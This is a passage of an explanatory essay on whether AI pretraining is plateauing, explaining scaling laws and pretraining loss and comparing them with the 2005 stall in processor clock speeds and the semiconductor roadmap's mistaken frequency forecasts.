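# What past technology scaling transitions suggest about a pretraining plateau and the next training paradigm

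## What are the three ways of scaling AI, and what would a plateau be?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, computer code and other output one piece at a time. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using far more computation on methods that change comparatively little. They can add computation at three points. Pretraining scaling adds it to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement-learning scaling adds it to a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Inference-time scaling adds it while the finished model works on an answer.

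A scaling regime is a period in which a technology improves mainly by increasing one input or shrinking one dimension. A transition is a shift of progress from one regime to another, which may replace the first or add to it. AI seems to have gone through a transition recently. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining, and pretraining then picked up again. Other industries have longer records of such shifts, which provide evidence about whether anyone can predict the next one. This matters to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because some of their methods suit one way of scaling better than another.

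### Pretraining and its loss

Pretraining uses computation and text to produce a base model, which is a model with no later training. The task is always to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that did. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store.

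The usual measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly the base model predicts text it did not train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model takes the first three words as input and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in ten gives 2.30, so lower is better. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are other names for the same number. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

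Losses from different developers are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out, they depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A fall in loss within one family of models, measured on the same test text, is much easier to interpret.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at answering time

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose results can be graded, such as a mathematics exercise with a known answer or a programming task with tests. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, training makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Both producing the attempts and learning from them use computation, and developers track the model's success on tasks. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models to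 solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. *Will scaling work?*, an essay from late 2023, gives the example of a long mathematical proof that the model completes one time in a hundred. A thousand attempts then give about ten successes to reward. If the model never completes the proof, and the grader looks only at the finished result, a thousand attempts teach it nothing. So reinforcement learning depends on pretraining even when it is credited with new abilities. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets the model apply it.

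Inference-time scaling leaves the model unchanged. The user or developer pays for a longer stretch of reasoning before the reply, for several attempts from which a checker picks the best, or for several copies of the model working together as agents. Training is a cost that a developer pays once per model; this one comes back with every answer. The gains show up as a higher score for the same model. Artificial Analysis, on its *OpenAI* comparison page, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 60 points on its index of intelligence at the "high" effort setting, 62 at the next setting up, and 62 again at the maximum. A score of this kind means little without the spending behind it, and a survey by Tom Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes* for July 2026, covers metrics that track how an agent's performance changes with expenditure. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

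Pretraining loss does not reflect any of this, because it measures only the base model. It is a component measure, which describes one part of a system, as clock frequency describes a computer's processor. A system measure describes what the whole system achieves, such as how fast a program runs or how many tasks a model completes. One common system measure for AI is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. An example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI.

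In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much the two kinds of measure can diverge. The study covered 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and modelled their ECI scores as a function of the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models' scores rose over that period. Tracking only loss would therefore have missed much of the improvement in these models. It is uncertain whether the same ratio holds inside the closed laboratories, and Ivanov does not claim that it does.

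### The scaling formula

Of the three ways of scaling, pretraining has the best-known formula. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed that loss falls predictably as models grow, and advised developers to put most new computation into size. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice by training more than 400 models, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla with the same computation as an existing model, Gopher, but a quarter of its size and more than four times its data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

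One of their methods was to fit all the measured losses to a single equation:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

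Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or $6ND$ in all. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold therefore requires about 100 times the computation, and it lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

These constants have since been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The causes were rounding and fitting software that had stopped too early. Their own constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. These imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the earlier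 fit implied about 70. The table extends the worked case by one step and compares the two fits.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

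### What "plateau" can mean

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in the gains from a way of scaling. People use the word for at least three situations, and each requires different evidence.

Sometimes they mean that the input can no longer grow, because text, electricity or money may run out. The last row of the table calls for 140 trillion tokens, and the formula assumes that nearly all of them are new to the model, since the original experiments mostly avoided repeating data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the same equation to study training with limited data. In this kind of plateau, the curve can still be accurate, but developers can't get the inputs they need to move further along it.

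More often they mean that each increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, which has been true from the start. In the worked case, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. The same formula produces both numbers. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06, roughly halving at each step, and plotting it against computation on logarithmic scales gives almost a straight line. Steady diminishing returns like these are normal while scaling is working. In a break from this trend, large training runs would finish well above their predicted loss, and still larger ones would miss by more.

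A break is harder to recognize than to define, partly because the line itself is uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022 formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further their computation exceeds that of the original runs. A run that does worse than predicted may therefore mean only that the line was wrong. For example, the original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the 700-billion-parameter model, slightly below the floor of the corrected fit, so two analyses of largely the same experiments lead to different conclusions about whether any amount of scaling could reach that loss.

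Charts of loss against release date, such as the one OpenAI published in November 2026, do not show what each model cost to train. Raschka would like to see the same plot with computation on the horizontal axis. A flat stretch over time could mean that returns collapsed, that the developer spent no more on pretraining, or that it was aiming at something other than the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget, and many developers train small models far past it because small models are cheap to run. Loss can also start falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than over the preceding years.

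In the remaining sense of "plateau", the component measure keeps improving but the system measure does not. For example, loss falls, but the model completes no more tasks than before. Some apparent cases are artifacts, since a benchmark on which models already score near 100% has no room left to show progress. Others may be temporary. Du and colleagues (2024) argue that lower loss can bring abilities that were absent in earlier models, and that nobody could have predicted all of them by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Flat task performance is therefore weak evidence about what the next drop in loss will bring.

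In AI, the reverse has recently happened, with the system speeding up while the component stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. Across the field, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability metrics. "Progress has plateaued" could have been true of one measure in that period and false of another, so testing the claim requires specifying the measure.

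### Why people compare AI with chips

Computer chips are the best-known technology to have hit a limit on one measure and kept improving on others. Processor clock frequencies stopped rising around 2005, when Dennard scaling (the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together gives faster chips at constant power per unit of area) broke down, and computing kept advancing in other ways. A stall in pretraining loss would clearly resemble this, but the resemblance alone predicts nothing. The comparison is useful only if it supplies facts that people in AI could have used beforehand: whether engineers forecast the limit and on what grounds, when it arrived compared with their forecasts, and what followed, including whether anyone had identified the successor, the technology that carried progress on. These need to be judged separately, because an engineer could be right about the physics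 of a limit, wrong by a decade about its date, and have no idea what would come next.

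## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising around 2005?

A processor's clock is a regular electrical pulse, and on each pulse the circuits complete one small step. In 1979 Intel's 8088 ran at 5 MHz, or five million pulses a second. By 2004 the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, more than 750 times as fast. Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel called off the faster version it had planned. Heat had stopped the rise in clock speeds. Engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which let them raise the frequency without producing too much heat, but by about 2005 they could hardly lower it any further.

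### The rule from 1974

A transistor in a processor is a switch. Current flows through a channel in the silicon when there is enough voltage on the gate, an electrode that sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the switch turns on. Since the 1980s most processors have used a circuit style called CMOS, which consumes power mainly while switches are changing state. The power of a circuit that switches on every clock cycle is then

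$$P = C \times V^2 \times f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance (the charge the circuit must move for each volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency. Voltage matters most because it enters as a square: a cut of 10% saves 19% of the power.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks by a factor $k$ in every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator. Their recipe also divides the voltages by $k$ and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $k$. The rest follows in steps:

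1. Length and width fall by $k$, so area falls by $k^2$ and $k^2$ times as many transistors fit in the same space.
2. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed. The current falls by $k$.
3. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by $k^2/k = k$.
4. The delay is the time the current needs to move the charge, $CV/I$. It falls by $k$, so the frequency can rise by $k$.
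5. Power changes by $(1/k) \times (1/k^2) \times k = 1/k^2$.

Each transistor uses $1/k^2$ as much power, and $k^2$ times as many fit in the same area, so power per unit of area does not change. Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged" even if the chip holds many more circuits. They tested the rule with $k = 5$, making transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometers thick. The measured currents matched closely once they rescaled the smaller device's voltages and currents by five.

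The usual shrink from one generation of chips to the next was by a factor of about 1.4, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The table shows one such generation under the 1974 rule, and then with the voltage fixed.

| Multiplied by, in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
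| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, dates the break to 2004 and explains it by the rise in power per unit of area, which about doubles with each chip generation when the voltage is fixed. Three generations would raise it 7.5 times. Even at a constant clock speed, it would rise 40% per generation.

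### Why the voltage stopped falling

In this period engineers named each generation of chips after the approximate size of its smallest features. The supply voltage stayed at 5 V from the 2-micrometer generation to the 0.5-micrometer one, so that new chips would work with existing systems. It then fell until the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s, though accounts differ on how closely it followed the rule. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes it as roughly proportional to feature size. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), which presents a database of 790 processors, found that it fell only with about the square root of feature size. After 130 nanometers it barely fell. So the industry followed the rule only loosely, and for only about a decade, until the early 2000s.

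The voltage stopped falling because of the threshold. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so cutting the supply alone makes the transistor slow. The threshold has to come down too, and that increases leakage, the current that flows through a transistor that is supposed to be off. The threshold works as an energy barrier. Heat gives electrons a wide range of energies, so a few always have enough to get over, and their number grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower. In the form the National Research Council uses, the leakage of a transistor with no voltage on its gate is

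$$I_{\text{off}} = I_0 \, e^{-V_{th}/(\alpha v_T)}$$

Here $V_{th}$ is the threshold voltage and $I_0$ is about 1 microampere per micrometer of transistor width. The factor $\alpha$, about 1.3, reflects how effectively the gate moves the barrier, and $v_T$ is the thermal voltage, 26 millivolts at room temperature. With these values, leakage rises tenfold for every 78-millivolt reduction in threshold voltage at room temperature, and for every 96-millivolt reduction at 100 °C. The Council gives a round figure of 100 millivolts.

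Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, each a micrometer wide and all switched off. At a threshold voltage of 800 millivolts, which was once typical, they leak a total of roughly one millionth of an ampere. At 300 millivolts they leak 0.1 amperes, at 200 they leak 1 ampere, and at 100 they leak 10 amperes, which is 10 watts with a supply of about 1 V. Each 100-millivolt reduction multiplies the leakage by ten, so the early reductions added almost no current while the late ones added a prohibitive amount.

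Dennard and colleagues had identified this problem in 1974. They concluded that for devices at room temperature "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", because the thermal voltage depends on temperature and not on size. They considered lowering the operating temperature by the same factor $k$, but electrons would then move more easily through the silicon, which would upset the other relationships. They were worried about memory chips, which need low leakage to hold their data. The typical commercial transistor in their paper had a threshold of about 2 V, far too high for leakage to affect a processor's power. The date when leakage would start to matter could not be calculated from the formula alone, because it also depended on how fast the industry shrank its transistors and how much wasted power buyers would accept.

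By the 90-nanometer generation, leakage had become a noticeable share of a chip's power. Engineers stopped routinely lowering the threshold voltage and began choosing the value that minimized total power. According to Horowitz and colleagues, that minimum occurs when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. For a simple 90-nanometer circuit, they calculated a best threshold of 189 mV with a 0.7 V supply and 182 mV with a 1 V supply. Designers who lowered the supply voltage within that range therefore had no reason to lower the threshold too.

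### Leakage through the insulator

The 1974 rule also requires a thinner insulator in every generation. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how this layer of silicon dioxide shrank from about 100 nanometers to 1.2, or five atoms. An electron has no exact position, and the wave that describes where it might be is wider than five atoms. Some electrons therefore appear on the far side of the layer without having had the energy to cross it, an effect called tunneling. Electrons began to leak through the insulator in chips made in 2001, and two years later the leak was some 100 times as large. Intel stopped thinning the layer at the 90-nanometer generation.

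Chipmakers had been looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide since the 1990s, and in 2007 Intel began producing chips with a hafnium-based insulator. The new layer was thick enough to block tunneling, but it let the gate's electric field through as well as a much thinner layer of silicon dioxide would. Electrons still crossed the barrier in the channel, however, and clock speeds did not start rising again. The National Research Council expected the same limit in any device that controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier, including transistors made from nanotubes or graphene.

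### Doing less in each clock cycle

Smaller transistors account for only part of the earlier rise in frequency. A clock cycle has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of logic circuits, so its length depends on the speed and number of those circuits. Dennard scaling made the circuits faster. Processor designers also shortened the chain by pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line. Each stage does less work, so the clock cycle can be shorter.

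Engineers measure a clock cycle in units of one basic delay, the time an inverter (the simplest logic circuit) takes to drive four copies of itself. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 of these delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004, according to the National Research Council. Intel's 386 had two pipeline stages, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz if clock frequency had risen only in proportion to circuit speed. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, which compares the fastest chips of successive generations, found that longer pipelines had no very pronounced effect on clock speed. That comparison does not separate pipeline length from other design changes made at the same time, so the count of delays per cycle is better evidence.

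Pipelining raised power as well as frequency. Under the 1974 rule, frequency should have increased by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but it about doubled, and power per unit of area grew roughly 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005. Other features added for speed also increased power use. The National Research Council cites a comparison in which the Pentium 4, adjusted for manufacturing technology, was about 6 times faster than the i486 of the late 1980s but used 23 times the power. Such increases were manageable when processors ran on a few watts, but the practical limit for air cooling is about 130 watts, and the fastest chips were close to it by the early 2000s.

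Raising the clock speed also brought shrinking performance gains, because a faster clock does not make main memory respond any sooner. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (Intel Technology Journal, 2004) noted that programs spent a growing share of their running time waiting for data as frequency rose. If a program spends half its time waiting for data, doubling the frequency makes it only 1.33 times as fast. Dennard and colleagues had seen a related problem with wires, since shrinking a wire does not reduce the time a signal takes to travel along it.

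Even so, Danowitz and colleagues point out that still shorter pipeline stages were feasible and might have given the best performance, and that the industry gave them up because they wasted energy. In May 2004, Intel canceled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, in favor of chips with two processors, as Burt reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (2004). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble producing high-frequency chips at 90 nanometers. Two years later, Naffziger, a senior engineer at Intel's rival AMD, gave a presentation, *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (2006), that described the industry returning to moderate pipelines that were about twice as power-efficient.

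### Moore's law continued

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often confuse it with Dennard scaling, which concerns how fast those transistors can switch and how much power they use. Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds stalled. Danowitz and colleagues found that new manufacturing generations arrived roughly every two years from 90 nanometers on, slightly faster than before. Intel's 2007 dual-core processors had more than 400 million transistors, and its quad-core processors had more than 800 million.

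The two trends are still connected through heat. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, decades of adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. Transistor counts could keep growing after 2005 partly because designers stopped raising clock speeds. Kogge estimates that voltage also kept falling slowly, by about 7% per generation. According to the power formula, at a constant clock speed this decline reduces the increase in power per unit of area from 40% to about 22%. Designers could offset some of the remaining increase by using simpler processors and stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

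Transistors also kept getting faster. Designers used the extra speed to fit more logic into each cycle, so processors could do more work per cycle at the same clock frequency.

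## How well did the chip industry forecast the stall?

Throughout this period, the chip industry published a joint forecast called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its tables projected clock frequency, voltage, transistor size and many other figures up to 15 years ahead. The contributors knew about the leakage and heat that ended the rise in clock speeds, but their tables still showed clock speeds climbing steeply until the 2007 edition, which came out more than three years after Intel had changed course.

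### How the roadmap worked

The US Semiconductor Industry Association produced national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, and in 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. From 1999 the five associations published a new edition in odd years and a smaller update in even years. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) drew on 839 volunteer experts, just over half of them from chipmakers and most of the others from suppliers, universities and research institutes. They worked in twelve groups, each of which wrote a chapter on a subject such as design, packaging or lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon).

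The clock forecasts were in the overall tables, which a central committee drew up early on to keep the chapters consistent. The committee based these tables partly on the "compelling economic strategy" of keeping up the industry's historical pace, and intended them as an ambitious "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to become conservative.

Contributors colored each table cell by how close the industry was to achieving its figure. White meant that manufacturers were already refining a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. People in the industry called the red region the "red brick wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a slide deck by the chair of the 2001 design group, also defined a red brick as something that needs billions of dollars of research and development.

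A red cell could mean that contributors expected the industry to reach the figure eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any method proposed so far. It could also mean that they expected the industry never to reach it. Readers could not tell from the color which meaning applied.

The 1999 edition placed the wall at the 100-nanometer generation, expected by 2005. In 2001 the contributors moved the date up to as early as 2003, because manufacturers were shrinking transistors faster than planned and would reach the unsolved problems sooner. Robertson (2001), in *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, reported from a meeting on the draft that the industry had solved a few of the red problems since 1999. Most remained, and members had pushed some back by a year or more.

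Chipmakers then got past the wall and kept producing new generations of chips. The contributors had warned that transistors might stop shrinking, but clock speeds stopped rising instead.

### The clock forecasts

The table compares frequency forecasts from five editions of the roadmap with the frequencies of the fastest processors sold by each date. The 1999 figure comes from Robertson, and the later ones come from the 2001 ITRS, the roadmap's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) and *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007). Frequencies are in gigahertz, and the number in parentheses is the forecast divided by the actual frequency.

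| Edition | For 2005 | For 2007 | For 2010 | For 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.15 (1.1) | | | |
| 2001 | 5.17 (1.4) | 6.74 (1.4) | 11.5 (2.2) | 28.8 (5.2) |
| 2003 | 5.20 (1.4) | 9.29 (2.0) | 15.1 (2.9) | 39.7 (7.2) |
| 2005 | 5.20 (1.4) | 9.29 (2.0) | 15.1 (2.9) | 39.7 (7.2) |
| 2007 | | 4.70 (1.0) | 5.88 (1.1) | 9.18 (1.7) |
| Fastest processor sold | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

This comparison makes the roadmap look more accurate than a comparison with desktop chips would. The 3.8 GHz chip is Intel's Pentium 4, but the other three are IBM processors for expensive servers and mainframes. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at about 3 GHz in 2007 and 4 GHz in 2016. The 2001 edition's forecast for 2016 was too high by a factor of 7 relative to Intel's fastest desktop chip that year, and the 2003 edition's by a factor of 10.

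The 2001 edition overestimated 2005 clock speeds by 36%, compared with 9% for the 1999 edition, although its contributors had two more years of data. The error came from the growth rate. Between 2001 and 2005 the 2001 edition's forecast rose by about 32% a year and the 1999 edition's by about 19%, while actual speeds rose by about 17%. The 2001 edition's starting figure was too low, at 1.68 GHz for 2001, when Intel was already selling a 2 GHz chip. The contributors had seen transistors shrink faster than planned in the late 1990s and put faster shrinking into the new schedule. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, one of the roadmap's leaders, had described the draft to Robertson in these terms, and faster shrinking implied faster clocks.

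The 2003 edition was more optimistic again for every year from 2004 on. The 2005 ITRS repeated the 2003 clock figures and extended them to 73 GHz in 2020. It kept the 5.2 GHz forecast for 2005, although no processor on sale that year ran faster than 3.8 GHz.

A footnote in the 2005 edition explains the long-run forecast. From 2007 on, a clock cycle would last 12 inverter delays, the unit of circuit speed described in the previous section. The delay itself would shrink by 14.7% a year as transistors improved. Frequency would therefore grow each year by a factor of

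$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.147} = 1.172$$

or about 17%. Power does not appear anywhere in this calculation. Even the 12 delays were optimistic, because Kahng had put the practical limit at about 14 to 16, which would make the clock 14% to 25% slower.

The 2007 ITRS kept the forecast of 17% annual growth in the speed of individual transistors but cut the forecast for clock speed growth to about 8%. Its footnote attributes the cut to the recent slowdown in actual clock speeds and the need to keep a chip within 200 watts. Starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007, growth of 17.2% a year would have given 51 GHz in 2022, whereas the new forecast was 14.3 GHz.

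That was still too high. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022 could reach 5.8 GHz in short bursts, so the 2007 edition's forecast was about 2.5 times too high. The 2011 edition seems to have cut growth again, to about 4% a year, although it also changed how it measured frequency. From 2007 to 2016, the record in the table's last row rose by only 1.8% a year. Each cut roughly halved the forecast growth rate, but the new rate was still too high.

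The roadmap published in 2003 overestimated 2016 clock speeds by a factor of 7.2. A forecast of no further progress would have been closer, because Intel's fastest processor in the summer of 2003 ran at 3.2 GHz, which was too low for 2016 by a factor of 1.7.

### Voltage and gate length

The contributors corrected their voltage forecasts sooner. The 2001 ITRS forecast that the supply voltage of high-performance processors would fall from 1.1 V in 2001 to 0.9 V in 2005 and 0.4 V in 2016. The 1999 edition had forecast 0.3 V by 2014. The 2003 ITRS doubled the figure for 2016 to 0.8 V, and the next two editions kept it. Desktop processors in 2016 needed around 1.2 V at full speed, so the 2001 figure was too low by a factor of three and the later ones by a factor of 1.5. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so a chip with the same capacitance and frequency would use nine times the power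 expected from the 2001 figure, and a little over twice the power expected from the later ones.

So by 2003 the contributors had accepted that voltage would fall much more slowly. In that year's edition they also raised the clock forecast for 2016 from 28.8 to 39.7 GHz, and both changes increase power consumption.

Gate length is the distance that current travels under the gate of a transistor, and shorter gates switch faster. All four editions from 2001 to 2007 forecast gates of 9 nanometers for 2016. The contributors had doubts from the start, since the 2001 edition describes channels of that length as a challenge to "the most optimistic projections". Intel was already behind schedule in 2007, when its gates measured about 35 nanometers instead of the 25 in the tables. Later editions extended the schedule. In 2016, Intel's processors had gates of about 20 nanometers, more than twice the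 earlier forecast of 9.

The same tables were much more accurate on transistor counts. The 2001 edition forecast that a high-performance chip in 2016 would have 8.8 billion transistors. Intel's largest mainstream server processor that year had about 7.2 billion, though on a chip about 50% larger than the roadmap assumed. The same process produced a transistor forecast that was within about 20% after 15 years and another forecast that was wrong by a factor of five.

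### Intel's 10 GHz plans

Intel publicly shared the roadmap's optimism. In December 2000 it announced an experimental transistor and said the design would lead within five to ten years to processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Dual-core chips reached that transistor count on time, in 2007, but no processor on sale has come close to 10 GHz. The 2003 roadmap also forecast that speed, for about 2008.

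Some people at Intel saw the heat problem early. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior executive, told a conference of chip engineers that if trends continued, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor within a few years. Intel still kept developing faster versions of the Pentium 4 until May 2004, when it canceled one called Tejas.

The cancellation was the clearest public evidence up to that point that the clock forecasts were wrong, and it came from the company that had pushed clock speeds hardest. The next full edition of the roadmap, 19 months later, repeated the previous edition's clock figures wherever the two overlapped.

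### What the engineers knew

The industry made these errors even though the physics was already known. Dennard and colleagues had described the leakage problem in 1974. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling and discussed electrons tunneling through the gate's insulator, but concluded that both problems would stay manageable until 2004. Clock speeds stalled at almost exactly that time. The paper did not predict a stall, but it gave a better idea of when trouble would start than any of the roadmap's clock tables.

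The 1995 and 2003 editions of *Digital Integrated Circuits*, a standard textbook by Jan Rabaey, both said that power was becoming the dominant concern in chip design and that no new technology that would relieve it seemed to be coming. The 2001 ITRS also listed leakage as a main challenge and estimated that chips for portable devices might need a new insulating material by around 2005. Intel introduced a new insulating material in 2007.

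The roadmap's chapter on types of chip explained why clock speeds could no longer double with every generation. It gave three reasons in 2001 and four in 2003 and 2005. By 2007 the four were that circuits cannot form a clean clock pulse shorter than six to eight inverter delays, that each added pipeline stage adds a fixed delay, that affordable packaging cannot remove the heat of very deep pipelines, and that design improvements increasingly went into compensating for slow wires. The contributors did not add a limit on the chip's total power until 2007. Before then, they had listed heat as an argument against very deep pipelines, but not as a limit on frequency itself.

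Kahng, who chaired the design group, was telling students about a power limit in June 2002, five years before it appeared among the chapter's reasons. His slides from that month include the phrases "Power knob running out" and "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node", and call for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. Clock frequency had been doubling every two years, and his group had already slowed its forecast to a doubling about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that, but it still badly underestimated the slowdown.

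The slides also show that the roadmap planned to lower the threshold voltage almost to zero, from 190 millivolts in 2001 to 50 in 2007 and 3 in 2013, when the transistor would barely switch off. Leakage per micrometer of transistor width would rise a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016, to 10 microamperes. If half of the 8.8 billion transistors planned for 2016 were off at any moment, and each were a tenth of a micrometer wide, they would leak about 4,400 amperes in total, or 1,800 watts at 0.4 V. The limit in the tables for the whole chip was 288 watts. Kahng answered that designers would use the leakiest transistors only where speed mattered and would shut down idle parts of the chip.

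The 2005 ITRS has a similar conflict between its tables, and the power formula from the previous section makes it visible. Between 2008 and 2020 the forecasts for a high-performance chip of constant size change as follows:

- The number of transistors rises by a factor of 16 while their dimensions shrink by a factor of about 4, so total capacitance rises roughly fourfold.
- Voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.7 V, so its square falls by half.
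- Frequency rises from 11 to 73 GHz, a factor of 6.7.

Multiplying these factors gives about 13 times as much power, if the same share of the transistors is switching. The table of allowable power lists 198 watts for the whole period. So the limit that the contributors cited in 2007 was already in the 2005 edition, a few pages from the clock forecast, but nobody had checked the forecast against it.

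The contributors had also considered slower growth. Kahng's slides show a scenario from the 2000 update in which clock speeds rise only as fast as shorter gates allow, with no help from new designs. It reaches 1.7 GHz at a gate length of 65 nanometers, which the 1999 schedule placed in 2005, and 4.8 GHz at 22 nanometers, which it placed in 2014. Intel was already selling chips more than twice as fast as the scenario's figure in 2005, but the fastest chips of 2014 ran at close to 4.8 GHz. Because the scenario came close to the 2014 speeds without including heat, it is weak evidence that anyone had understood the stall in advance.

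### Targets or predictions?

The usual defense of the roadmap is that its figures were targets, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The 2001 ITRS says it was written "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on its historical trends. It warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to take every number as certain to come true. Kahng listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the process, so the people running it knew the two purposes conflicted.

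But the forewords of the 2001 and 2005 editions also say that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" of the industry over 15 years. The 2001 edition calls its tables "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive, and says that its clock figures are meant to forecast the maximum frequency.

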